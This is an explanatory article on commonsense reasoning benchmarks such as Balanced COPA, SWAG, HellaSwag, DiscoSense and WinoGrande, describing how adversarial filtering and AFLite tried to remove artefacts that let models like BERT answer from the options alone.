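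They also built a stricter test, BCOPA-CE. It pairs each of COPA's 500 test premises with one real cause and one real effect, and uses each premise twice, once with a question about the cause and once with a question about the effect. Only the question changes, so by the same proof a model that ignores the question scores exactly 50%, even if it uses the premise. BERT scored 51.5%. DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, scored 72.3%, compared with 91.6% on the original test, while people got at least 99%. All four models in the study did worse on BCOPA-CE after training on Balanced COPA. The test is narrower than COPA, though, since it measures only whether a model can tell causes from effects.

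Schwartz and Stanovsky show that balancing has a limit, because a training set in which every combination of words occurred equally often with each label would contain nothing to learn. They also argue that some associations, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, are common sense that models ought to learn.

### The cost of writing pairs

A mirrored premise must reverse the answer without pointing too directly to the new one, and stay close to the original in length, style and wording. Some edits are subtle. In one item, "I received a package in the mail" became "I received someone's package in the mail", which changes the more plausible result from curiosity to a trip to the post office. A reader can easily miss the changed word, and someone else's package might arouse curiosity too.

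Kavumba and colleagues had crowd workers answer 100 items from each set. The majority answer was correct on all of the original items and 97% of the balanced ones. Agreement between workers fell further, from 0.973 to 0.798 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So the balanced set gains its guarantee about the options, but its items are somewhat less clear.

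This work is also hard to hand over to crowd workers. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which deals with small edits that change the right answer, recommends that a test's own authors write them. Sets made this way tend to be small, which makes scores imprecise. An accuracy of about 75% has a margin of error of roughly four points on 500 items and about six points on COPA's 190 easy items.

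Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, looked for a remedy that needed fewer balanced items. They trained RoBERTa on 450 original COPA items and used 100 balanced ones to guide its training. It scored 92.6% on easy items and 89.7% on hard ones, slightly better than with all 1,000 balanced items. This method changes the model and leaves the test's answer options unchanged.

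They also examined Commonsense Explanation, in which a model picks one of three reasons why a statement such as "He drinks apple" makes no sense. Chance is 33.3%, but two sizes of RoBERTa scored 82.1% and 85.4% from the options alone. The most useful word was "not", which is natural in an explanation of why something is impossible. The larger model did use the statement when given it, scoring 79.1% on the 449 items that the smaller one could not reliably answer from the options.

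Balanced COPA is still in use, for example in *PoETa v2* (2025), a collection of tests in Portuguese. The original COPA has become easy for language models. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 97.6% on it in Roemmele and Gordon's experiments. They also asked eleven language models to write new COPA items, which could save much of the labour. People accepted only 46% of the items from the best model and 10% from the worst. One rejected item asked what happened after "we" opened an envelope. The key was finding $1,000 inside, and the distractor was finding nothing.

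## SWAG: machine-written wrong endings selected to fool a classifier

Mirrored pairs need careful human writers, and Balanced COPA has only 1,000 items. SWAG has 113,557 because Zellers and colleagues automated the writing of wrong endings. A language model produced the endings, and a set of classifiers picked out those that were hardest to tell from real ones. The researchers named this selection adversarial filtering. The test cost $23,000, or about 20 cents an item. It was hard for the models of August 2018, but two months later BERT scored almost as well as people, though it could answer most of the items without the context.

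### Captions and candidate endings

About 51,000 of the items come from ActivityNet Captions, which describes YouTube clips of activities such as gymnastics or guitar playing. The other 62,000 come from a collection of film descriptions and scripts. The researchers paired each caption with the next one, but left out film captions more than 25 seconds apart because they might describe unrelated events. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, then split the second caption after its subject. In the piano item, "She" became part of the context and "nervously sets her fingers on the keys" became the real ending.

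The wrong endings came from an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. The researchers trained it on books and then on captions, and used it to generate 1,023 different endings for each context. They avoided beam search, which searches for the most probable sentences, because real captions are less predictable than its output and a classifier would easily detect the difference. They also trained five copies of the LSTM on different parts of the data, so that no copy wrote endings for contexts whose real endings it had been trained on.

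The machine-written endings tended to use words that fit the scene but often made little physical sense. Zellers and colleagues considered this ideal for their purpose, presumably because people would notice mistakes that a simple classifier would miss.

### The filtering procedure

Each item starts with nine of its 1,023 candidates as distractors. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Split the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
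2. Train a classifier on the training items to give real endings higher scores than distractors.
3. In each test item, find the easy distractors, which are those that score lower than the real ending.
4. Replace two of the easy distractors with unused candidates that score higher than the ones they replace.
5. Go back to step 1 with a new random split, and stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

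Each item is in the test portion in about one round out of five, so its distractors change only occasionally, while the classifier changes every round.

Zellers and colleagues also gave a formal definition of what the procedure is meant to achieve. Let D be the set of N items, f the type of classifier, θ its adjustable parameters and L a measure of its error. The quantity to make large is

$$I(D, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta_i^*}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big), \qquad \theta_i^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L\big(f_\theta, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

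The leave-one-out error is the classifier's average error on each item when it is trained on all the others. If this error is high, what the classifier learns from some items does not help it with the rest. Computing it exactly would take one training run per item. Choosing the best distractors is even harder, because changing one item alters the training data for all the others. The random splits are an approximation that takes less computation.

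Gururangan and colleagues had pointed out that removing one cue can create another. Training a new classifier in each round prevents this. Suppose real endings are longer than distractors, and the filter responds by selecting very long distractors. These would fool a fixed classifier, but a new one would learn that the longest endings are wrong, and the next replacements would be shorter.

Unlike mirroring, adversarial filtering defeats only classifiers like the one in the filter, so the definition holds for only one type of classifier at a time. A model of another type may still find cues.

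### One round on an invented item

This example has four distractors instead of nine. The context is "A girl wades into the lake. She", and a higher score means the classifier rates the ending as more likely to be real.

| Ending | Score | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| splashes water at her brother. | 0.62 | key | key |
| smiles at the camera. | 0.55 | distractor | distractor |
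| dries her hair with a towel. | 0.40 | distractor | distractor |
| swims the boat on her hair. | 0.21 | distractor | removed |
| is the water and the water. | 0.08 | distractor | removed |
| puts the lake in her bag. | 0.66 | unused | distractor |
| walks along the pavement. | 0.48 | unused | distractor |
| lake of to the is. | 0.03 | unused | unused |

At first the key has the highest score, so the classifier gets the item right and all four distractors are easy. Suppose the algorithm replaces the two lowest-scoring distractors. The new ending about the lake in the bag scores higher than the key, so the classifier now gets the item wrong. The new ending about the pavement scores lower than the key. The algorithm can still accept it, because a replacement only has to score higher than the distractor it replaces, but a later round may remove it.

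Two of the remaining distractors are flawed in ways this classifier can't detect. Nobody can put a lake in a bag, but the sentence's words and their order are ordinary. The girl might well smile at the camera, so that ending is a false negative.

### The four models in the filter

Zellers and colleagues used a classifier that combined four small models, each suited to a different kind of stylistic cue. Perplexity, in the first row, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.

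| Model | Input | Cues it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network | Perplexity scores and the lengths of context and ending | Endings that are too predictable, too long or too short |
| Bag of words | The average of the second sentence's word vectors | Favourite words |
| Convolutional network | Sequences of two to five words | Favourite phrases |
| LSTM that reads in both directions | The 100 most common words, with parts of speech in place of all others | Unusual grammar |

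The perceptron's input also included the probability of the ending's last token. The generator had to stop after 25 tokens, so some of its sentences broke off in the middle, and an improbable last word could show that they were machine-written.

Makers of earlier fill-in-the-blank tests had used perplexity to choose wrong answers. Zellers and colleagues first tried something similar, but found that models could still exploit the result. In the final version, the filter used only the perceptron for the first 100 rounds, to save time. The combined accuracy of all four models changed little in those rounds and fell substantially only after the other three joined the filter. Over the whole process, accuracy dropped from about 60% to near chance.

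The bag-of-words model, the convolutional network and the second LSTM processed only the second sentence. Most of the filter therefore could not detect whether an ending fit the scene, and removed only endings that looked wrong on their own.

### Human checks

Crowd workers then saw each context with six endings, the real one and five of the nine that had survived the filter. They rated each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and chose the best and second best. If the real ending was one of these two, which happened 73.7% of the time, the researchers kept it as the correct answer. They discarded the machine-written ending in the top two, along with any gibberish. If four distractors remained, they used the three that seemed least likely to be true.

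The check removed many false negatives, but probably not all. Workers had rated a third of the machine-written endings as likely, and discarding the best one in each item does not remove every acceptable ending. *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Potts, includes an item about a man throwing darts at a target. The key is that another man "throws a dart at the target board", and one distractor is that he "throws darts at a disk".

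After the first 1,000 items, only one worker checked each item. Agreement between workers on the top two endings was 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement. Zellers and colleagues call this high, but at that level a fair number of mistakes could get through with only one worker checking.

Sometimes a worker preferred a machine-written ending to the real one. If the real ending came second, the researchers made an extra training item with the machine-written ending as the key. In these 25,618 items, 23% of the total, the key has the same source as the distractors. Including them in training made little difference to the models. The best one scored 58.5% with them and 59.2% without them. The validation and test sets contain only real endings as keys.

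### Early results

The researchers tested models with three amounts of text: the ending alone, the whole second sentence (which adds only its subject, such as "The dog"), and the full item. The table gives accuracy on the test set after training on items whose correct answers were real endings. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence, while ELMo uses a language model to adjust the word's vector to the rest of the sentence. ESIM is a network designed for natural language inference that compares two sentences word by word.

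| Model | Ending alone | Second sentence | Full item |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 26.9% | 27.8% | 28.0% |
| LSTM with GloVe | 31.8% | 32.4% | 43.6% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 42.9% | 46.7% | 50.6% |
| ESIM with ELMo | not tested | 45.7% | 59.2% |
| Five workers, majority vote | not tested | not tested | 88.0% |

The filter worked against simple models. FastText, which had done well on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, was close to chance on SWAG even when given the full item. Always picking the shortest ending scored 27.0%, so the human checks had not brought back a difference in length between right and wrong endings.

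ELMo played no part in the filtering, and an LSTM using it beat chance by 18 points without any context. In their discussion, Zellers and colleagues give this model's accuracy as 43.6%, which is its score on the validation set. Its test score is 42.9%. They also say that adding the subject improved accuracy by 3.1 points, but that figure compares a validation score with a test score. On the test set, the gain is 3.8 points.

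The best full model, ESIM with ELMo, had the same weakness. It beat chance by 34 points when given the full item and by 21 points when given only the second sentence, so it kept about 60% of its advantage without the first sentence. This seemed a minor problem at the time, because people scored almost 29 points higher than the best model. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle artefacts probably remained, but took the gap as a sign that a model would need more than artefacts to solve SWAG.

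The human score comes from only 100 questions, so its margin of error is about six points. The paper's first author, tested as an expert, scored 85.0%, and single workers scored 82.8%.

### BERT's score and where it came from

In October 2018, *BERT* reported that the large version of the model it introduced scored 86.3% on SWAG's test set, 27.1 points more than ESIM with ELMo. OpenAI's GPT, released earlier that year, scored 78.0%. Later models passed the five workers' 88.0%. HyperAI's list of published results, *Common Sense Reasoning On Swag*, has RoBERTa at 89.9% and DeBERTa at 90.8%.

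Three of SWAG's four makers helped to find out how BERT had done so well on the test. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) removed parts of SWAG's items, then trained and tested BERT-Large on what was left. The scores are for the validation set.

| BERT's input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Context and endings, with the words in each ending shuffled | above 76% |
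| Endings alone | 74.8% |
| Endings alone, with their words shuffled | 60.4% |

Without the context, BERT kept four-fifths of its advantage over chance. Even without context or word order, it scored slightly higher than ESIM with ELMo had on complete items. Real and machine-written endings must therefore differ a good deal in the words they contain.

These figures measure how much information the endings contain. They do not prove that BERT did not use the context when it had one, because the researchers trained a separate copy for each version of the test. The copy trained on full items may have used the context on many questions that a model could also answer from the endings alone.

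Zellers and colleagues also varied the number of training items. BERT needed only 64 to beat the 59% that ESIM with ELMo had reached with the entire training set, but more than 16,000 to get close to human accuracy. They concluded that BERT's success depended on learning the biases of this particular test. These results alone don't prove that, since a model might also need thousands of examples to learn about everyday events. But they make it hard to argue that BERT already had all the necessary common sense and only had to learn the format.

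Some further evidence comes from *CODAH* (2019), a commonsense test that people wrote to be difficult for models. After training on items from both SWAG and CODAH, BERT scored 69.5% on CODAH, while people scored 95.3%. BERT's near-human accuracy on SWAG therefore did not carry over to other commonsense questions. Some of the gap exists because the writers made the questions hard for models on purpose, so SWAG's artefacts can't explain all of it.

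### Why the filter had not worked

The four models in the filter might have been too weak to recognise distractors that BERT could, or the LSTM might have written too few convincing endings for any filter to choose from. To distinguish between these explanations, Zellers and colleagues reran the filter with BERT in place of the four small models. They used the ActivityNet captions and two sets of candidate endings, one from SWAG's LSTM and one from a GPT model fine-tuned on the captions.

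BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to chance, with GPT's endings but levelled off at about 75% with the LSTM's. Both runs used the same captions and the same filter model, so the difference must come from the generator.

Filtering can only select from the endings the LSTM has generated. Suppose two-thirds of real endings have some quality that the LSTM never produces, and the other third look exactly like its output. A classifier would get all of the first group right and a quarter of the second by guessing, for 75% accuracy however long the filter ran. The actual differences were surely more gradual, but they limit filtering in the same way. Generating more endings with the same LSTM would help only if some of them lacked these differences.

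The weak filter also contributed to BERT's high accuracy on SWAG. In another experiment, Zellers and colleagues used SWAG's original four models to filter endings that GPT had written for how-to articles, and this reduced BERT's accuracy only slightly. A better generator alone would therefore not have made SWAG hard for BERT, because the filter also has to detect the cues that later models will use. SWAG's makers could not have used BERT as the filter because it did not yet exist.

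### Filtering for style only

BERT may also have rejected some endings because they describe things that don't happen. In their 2018 paper, Zellers and colleagues give the example of riding a horse with a hose. They write that a broad definition of artefacts might include events that are unlikely in any context, but they chose a narrower definition and filtered only for style, which they considered more conservative.

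One of their items, for example, has the context "He pours the raw egg batter into the pan. He". The probabilities are the ones ESIM with ELMo assigned to the four endings.

| Ending | Status | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| lifts the pan and moves it around to shuffle the eggs. | key | 4.9% |
| drops the tiny pan onto a plate. | distractor | 93.5% |
| stirs the dough into a kite. | distractor | 1.5% |
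| swirls the stir under the adhesive. | distractor | 0.05% |

The model got this item wrong, but it easily rejected the last two endings. Anyone can reject them without reading about the eggs, which leaves two options and raises the accuracy of guessing from 25% to 50%.

There is a reasonable case for keeping implausible distractors, such as dough turning into a kite when someone stirs it. A model that rejects this ending because it is physically impossible has used common sense about the world. Removing every implausible ending would also favour plausible ones, which are more likely to be acceptable answers. The workers would then have had more false negatives to catch, with only one person checking most items.

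SWAG is supposed to measure whether a model can tell what happens next in a given situation, and an ending that would be absurd in any situation doesn't test that. Such an ending breaks Chizhov and colleagues' rule that the only reason a wrong option makes no sense should be how it relates to the context. A test of whether events are possible at all would be legitimate, but it would not need contexts.

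The choice also makes BERT's answer-only accuracy of 74.8% harder to interpret. BERT could be recognizing machine-written prose or impossible events, and the experiments don't separate the two. Shuffling the words does little to separate them, because "stirs", "dough" and "kite" are an odd combination in any order. Crowd workers cited malformed endings somewhat more often than implausible ones, but their reasons concern only items that ESIM with ELMo got wrong, so they don't show how much each contributes to BERT's accuracy.

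The same uncertainty applies to the 75% floor. The LSTM's endings may have been recognisable because it wrote clumsy English, rarely described a sensible event, or both. A stronger generator should do better at both. Zellers and colleagues suggested in 2018 that others could repeat the filtering as language models and classifiers improved.

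## HellaSwag: the same filter with stronger models

After BERT's success on SWAG, three of SWAG's makers and two colleagues released a harder version, HellaSwag, in May 2019. It has 70,000 items. The filtering procedure stayed the same, but one stronger model wrote the wrong endings and another selected them. People scored 95.6%, and BERT-Large, the best model at the time, scored 47.3%. Two months later, a new model scored 85.2%.

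### New models and a new source

Zellers and colleagues used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the filter model. They trained GPT further on the kinds of text in the test, then generated endings by picking each word at random, weighted by GPT's probabilities. For longer endings they excluded the least likely words, which together made up 2% of the probability.

The researchers varied BERT-Large's training settings from round to round, so the distractors had to fool many slightly different copies of the model. Sometimes a copy learned nothing and scored about 25%. Its predictions were then useless for filtering, so the researchers replaced no distractors in that round.

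HellaSwag also changed the source text. It kept the ActivityNet video captions, dropped the film descriptions and added about 80,000 passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles on a wide range of subjects. In the WikiHow items, the context is up to three sentences of an article, and the key is the text that follows.

One of these items comes from an article on excuses for unfinished homework. Its context is advice to blame technology, such as a crashed computer or a broken printer. The table gives part of each ending and the probability BERT-Large assigned to the whole ending.

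| Part of the ending | Status | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Most people, your teacher included, have experienced setbacks due to technological problems." | key | 29.1% |
| "Your problem might be your laptop failing to charge after a long flight." | distractor | 61.5% |
| "to blame you entire classroom, not just lab" | distractor | 9.4% |
| "Your excuses will hardly seem believable." | distractor | 0.0% |

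In the ending BERT chose, the pupil also flies at high speed and needs a traffic report. Zellers and colleagues suggest that BERT matched the plane, traffic and laptop to the topic of technology but did not detect that the ending makes no sense.

### How long an ending should be

The researchers filtered WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences. BERT's accuracy began between 70% and 90% and settled near 35% for one sentence, 40% for two and 50% for three. A longer ending gives a classifier more evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote it, so one sentence would be best if the only aim were to fool BERT.

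But people also need enough text to tell the endings apart. They scored only 60% on filtered video captions, whose endings average 13 tokens, but 93.5% on two-sentence WikiHow endings, which average 41. Zellers and colleagues suggest that an ending three times as long gives GPT three times as many chances to make a noticeable mistake. They chose two sentences as a compromise and called this length a "Goldilocks zone", in which most machine-written endings are absurd to people but still fool the best classifiers.

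A calculation shows why such a zone can exist. Suppose that in each 13-token stretch of machine-written text, a person has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake and a model has a 10% chance, independently of the other stretches. Over n stretches, the chance of noticing at least one mistake is 1 − 0.5ⁿ for the person and 1 − 0.9ⁿ for the model.

| Length of ending | Person notices | Model notices | Gap |
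|---|---|---|---|
| 13 tokens | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 39 tokens | 88% | 27% | 60 points |
| 78 tokens | 98% | 47% | 52 points |
| 130 tokens | 100% | 65% | 35 points |

The gap is widest at a middle length, because people already notice nearly everything by then, while the model needs longer endings. These numbers are invented, but the real results fit the pattern. The gap between people and BERT was about 35 points on captions and 52 on two-sentence WikiHow endings. With three sentences, BERT gained about ten more points, while people could have gained at most 6.5. However, the researchers report no human scores for one-sentence or three-sentence WikiHow endings. Their short endings also come from captions and their long ones from articles, so length may not explain the whole difference.

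### Replacing endings that people found realistic

People scored 60% on the filtered captions, which meant that they often preferred a machine-written ending to the real one. Many of the distractors that had fooled BERT were probably false negatives.

The researchers therefore had crowd workers check the items in several rounds:

1. A worker rates the real ending and five distractors, as in SWAG's check.
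2. The researchers combine the judgements so far, giving more weight to workers who have proved reliable, and estimate how likely people are to prefer each ending.
3. They keep the three wrong endings that people are least likely to prefer and replace the other two with new ones.
4. The next worker sees the revised item.

The researchers then kept the items on which workers were most likely to pick the real ending, 25,000 from the captions and 45,000 from WikiHow. The table compares scores on the filtered items before this check with scores on the final test set.

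| | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|
| People, before the check | 60% | 93.5% |
| People, final | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| BERT-Large, before the check | 25.5% | 41.1% |
| BERT-Large, final | 51.7% | 45.0% |

BERT's accuracy on captions doubled. The filter had selected wrong endings that BERT scored as likely to be correct, and the workers then removed those that people also found convincing. The replacements had more obvious faults, some of which BERT could also detect. Longer training may also explain part of the rise, because the researchers trained BERT for ten passes through the final data but only three during filtering.

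The researchers dropped items on which workers did not favour the real ending, and disqualified workers who tended to prefer machine-written ones. Some of the disqualified workers were surely careless, but others may have had a reasonable preference. The human score of 95.6% therefore shows that the remaining items are clear to people, but it is weak evidence of how well people can predict what happens next in general.

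### Results in 2019

The researchers chose distractors that were hard for BERT-Large, but these were also hard for weaker models, and BERT-Large still got the highest score of any model. GPT, which had generated the distractors, scored 41.7%. ESIM with ELMo, the best model in the original SWAG experiments, fell from 59.2% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag.

Half of the test items cover activities or how-to topics absent from the training items. BERT-Large scored 45.0% on these and 49.7% on the rest, so unfamiliar topics explain only a small part of HellaSwag's difficulty.

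Zellers and colleagues also trained BERT-Large on either SWAG or HellaSwag and tested it on the other. After training on SWAG, it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points less than after training on HellaSwag. Most of the loss came from WikiHow, where it scored 28%, close to chance. They concluded that solving SWAG had required little general common sense. The result is consistent with that, but how-to articles also differ from captions in length and style, and BERT scored only 43% on the WikiHow validation items even after training on such articles.

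In the other direction, BERT scored about 15 points lower on SWAG when it was trained on HellaSwag instead. It still scored 69% on SWAG's film descriptions, a type of text absent from HellaSwag. It may have learned something general about which events make sense. It may also have learned to recognise machine-written text, which would help it reject the clumsier endings that an LSTM wrote for SWAG.

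### Weaker filters and a forecast

The researchers wanted to know how models stronger than the filter would score on HellaSwag. No such models were available, so they filtered the WikiHow endings again with a weaker model, BERT-Base, and left out the human check. BERT-Large, which has about three times as many parameters as BERT-Base, scored 63% on the result.

Zellers and colleagues found this fairly reassuring, since a model three times the size of the filter had not solved the test. The result can also be read as a warning, because BERT-Large scored only about 41% on endings it had filtered itself, again without the human check. When a smaller model of the same type did the filtering, BERT-Large's accuracy was 22 points higher, up from 16 points above chance to 38.

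The HellaSwag paper also estimated how much computing power a model would need to match human accuracy. It converted the training times of known models into hours on one type of graphics processor (GPU), fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of those hours, and extended the line to the human score. Without better algorithms or hardware, the estimate was a billion GPU-hours, or more than 100,000 years on a single GPU.

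HellaSwag gives a reason to expect slow progress. People seldom write down what everyone knows, so a model may need a huge amount of text to learn some facts. In one item, a distractor advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds, and few texts explain why that is a bad idea.

### How the scores rose

Zellers and colleagues kept a public leaderboard until November 2024. Its main milestones were:

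| Model | Date | All items | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | May 2019 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 85.2% | 74.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| People | 2019 | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

Within two months, RoBERTa had closed almost four-fifths of the gap between BERT-Large and people. It is about the same size as BERT-Large, but Facebook trained it for longer and on more text, using far fewer than a billion GPU-hours. The forecast had made an exception for better algorithms, and better training mattered almost immediately. The experiment with BERT-Base gave no indication of this either, because it varied only the size of the model.

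WikiHow was harder than the captions for BERT-Large but 16 points easier for RoBERTa. The length of the endings may explain this reversal. If a model's chance of detecting a mistake in 13 tokens rises from 10% to 40%, its chance in 39 tokens rises from 27% to 78%. Longer distractors contain more mistakes, so a model that gets better at detecting mistakes improves most on the longest distractors. The Goldilocks zone therefore depended on the models of early 2019 as much as on the text.

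Progress then slowed. *DISCOSENSE* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022) gave 93.85% as the best result at that time, and *Task Compass* (2022) reported that a combination of three models had reached human level. GPT-4 was the first model on the researchers' own leaderboard to pass 95%. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained as an assistant, with ten solved examples in the prompt.

GPT-4's score is 0.3 points below the human score, a difference well within the margin of error. The human score comes from 400 items, each answered by a majority vote of five workers, and is accurate to within about two points. GPT-4 scored higher than people on WikiHow and lower on captions, which the overall scores don't show.

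Scores from 2026 vary with the test method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 88.0% for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, again before it was trained as an assistant, but without solved examples in the prompt. That is lower than GPT-4's score from three years earlier, but the test conditions differed, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the two models. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores of up to 96.4% for runs with ten examples. It also lists 99.1%, 98.6% and 98.2% from tests in October 2026 by the internet company Cloudflare, which posed each item as a decision among fixed options. Models built for such decisions write no text. According to Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper*, the company's own models of this kind give a probability for every allowed answer.

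A model that scores 99% agrees with the answer key more often than people do. On 6% of the captions, most workers preferred a distractor. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model that gets nearly all of these captions right has better judgement than the workers or is recognising human writing.

HellaSwag is still useful for comparing small models, which score well below the maximum. In one comparison in *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 model family, the scores range from 66.5% to 81.0%.

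### Rebuilding the test for each generation of models

Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually. They planned to build another test in the same format each time models solved the current one, using the best available generator and filter model. They argued that no one could say models had solved the task itself, rather than just one dataset, until building such a test became impossible.

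The plan's advantage over a fixed test is that a model that relies on artefacts will fail when the next edition removes them, while a model that understands the situations should still do well. The change from SWAG to HellaSwag worked this way, at least for the models that existed when HellaSwag came out.

Adversarial filtering depends on generators making mistakes that people notice and classifiers miss. This becomes harder as models improve, because better classifiers find more of the mistakes and better generators make fewer of them. If a generator writes only sensible endings, every distractor that survives the filter is a false negative. The filtered captions were already close to this point in 2019, when human accuracy was 60% with GPT's short endings. Human checks can remove such endings, but on the captions they also made the questions much easier for BERT.

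Zellers and colleagues wrote that this kind of commonsense task would remain unsolved until text generation was solved. The link is partly reasonable, because a program that never writes an absurd ending must encode a good deal of knowledge about ordinary events. But writing a sensible ending is a different skill from rejecting a wrong one. A model can stick to safe, common endings when it generates text, yet still accept a subtly wrong ending written by a person. Adversarial filtering could therefore stop producing usable tests before models had mastered the task.

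Keeping pace with models is another difficulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now take only months to master tests meant to last for years. Each new edition of HellaSwag would need more rounds of human checking, and its scores would not be comparable with those from the previous edition.

### DiscoSense: a later attempt with newer models

Bhargava and Ng used much the same method in 2022 to build DiscoSense, a test in which the solver picks the best ending after a sentence and a linking phrase such as "however" or "as a result". In one item, the sentence says that a waitress was nice but kept forgetting things, and the linking phrase is "For example". The correct ending is "She took forever to bring me my beer and fries." In one distractor, she remembers to add garlic butter to an order of shrimp, which would suit "however" better.

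They used 37 linking phrases, excluding any that allow too many good endings. For instance, almost anything can follow "and", so endings generated as distractors would often be correct.

Bhargava and Ng generated the endings with CTRL, a language model that takes an instruction about the kind of text to write. They trained it to treat the linking phrase as that instruction, so that its endings would suit the phrase as well as the topic. They made 20 versions of CTRL by shuffling the training data and used them in turn. In each round, they trained a new RoBERTa-Large, removed the distractors it most easily identified as wrong, and replaced them with endings from the next version of CTRL. After about 150 rounds, RoBERTa's accuracy had fallen to 34%, from between 86% and 90%.

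The human check was stricter than HellaSwag's. Three people answered each item, and a single wrong answer removed it. Filtering had covered 94,000 items, but the budget limited the final set to 13,056. Three other people then averaged 95.4% on that set.

The table shows how selected models did after training on DiscoSense, with the full item, without the linking phrase, and with the endings alone.

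| Model | Full item | Without the phrase | Endings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 34.3% | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 35.0% | 34.9% | 32.7% |
| ALBERT | 50.9% | 50.9% | 38.0% |
| ELECTRA | 65.9% | 56.8% | 43.3% |

The filter worked well against RoBERTa-Large and similar models, but ELECTRA beat chance by 41 points on full items and by 18 when given only the endings. ELECTRA had come out in 2020, before Bhargava and Ng built their test. They suspect that ELECTRA's original training helped. It learns by detecting which words in a text another model has replaced, which resembles telling machine-written endings from human ones.

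That cannot be its only advantage, because the context and linking phrase together raised its accuracy by 23 points. It was also the only one of the four that gained much from the linking phrase, which DiscoSense is supposed to test.

Training ELECTRA on DiscoSense before HellaSwag also raised its HellaSwag test score, from 85.75% with HellaSwag training alone to 90.76%. The two tests cover different subjects, but both use machine-written distractors that passed a filter. The gain could come from better common sense or from practice at recognising such distractors, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

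Bhargava and Ng acknowledged that ELECTRA's score points to artefacts or easy distractors that their filter had missed. They expected adversarial filtering to improve as language models improved, but advised researchers to look for ways to make hard tests without it.

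## WinoGrande: deleting questions that a simple classifier can predict

Adversarial filtering needs a language model to write spare distractors, and later models learned to recognise its writing. WinoGrande, another commonsense test from 2019, avoided this by using only questions written by people. A method called AFLite (short for lightweight adversarial filtering) then deleted the questions whose answers simple classifiers could predict reliably, which cut the set from about 47,000 questions to 12,282. The best model at the time scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%.

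### The Winograd format

WinoGrande is modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions that experts wrote in 2011. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to, and nearly all come in pairs of almost identical sentences called twins. In the best-known pair, one sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large," where "it" refers to the trophy. The other ends in "small," which makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The word that changes the answer is called the trigger word.

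Twins have the same two options but opposite answers, so a rule that uses only the options scores exactly 50% on them. But the rest of the sentence can still reveal the answer. In one flawed item from a related test, lions eat zebras "because they are predators". The word "predators" is so strongly associated with lions that a model can answer without working out who ate whom.

By 2019, language models were scoring about 90% on a version of the challenge. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked whether the models had acquired common sense or learned to use patterns like this one. An earlier analysis had found word associations that could reveal the answer in 13.5% of the experts' questions.

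### Collecting the questions

Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs, called twins. Each pair had to contain a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which made the topics much more varied in pilot tests. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the two sentences in a pair had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs described two people of the same gender, and others described two objects. The final questions have a blank in place of the pronoun.

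Three other workers checked each question. It passed if most of them chose the right answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words next to the pronoun were not enough to answer it. About 53,000 questions passed.

This check can find a giveaway in a single question. AFLite searches for patterns that only show up across thousands of questions, which workers can't find because they see the questions one at a time.

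### AFLite step by step

The researchers first trained RoBERTa on 5,000 of the questions, used another 1,000 to monitor the training, and discarded all 6,000. They then used this RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The filter works on the embeddings:

1. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a logistic regression on their embeddings to predict which of the two options is correct.
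2. Use it to predict the answers to all the other questions.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are 64 classifiers, each trained on a different random selection.
4. Give each question a score, which is the proportion of correct predictions from the classifiers that did not train on it.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Start again with the remaining questions. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 or no more than 10,000 questions remain.

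An invented example is "Nadia finished the soup but left the bread because the _ was delicious." In the first round, each classifier leaves out 37,000 of the 47,000 questions, so about 50 of the 64 classifiers do not train on this one. If 40 of those 50 correctly choose the soup, the question's score is 40/50 = 0.80. This is above the threshold, so AFLite deletes the question if its score is among the 500 highest.

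If 500 other questions score higher, the soup question stays and gets a new score in the next round. The deleted questions may have contained the same pattern, which would leave the new classifiers fewer examples to learn it from. If the soup question's score drops below 0.75, AFLite keeps it for that round. Deleting in small batches therefore lets AFLite remove some examples of a pattern without removing all of them.

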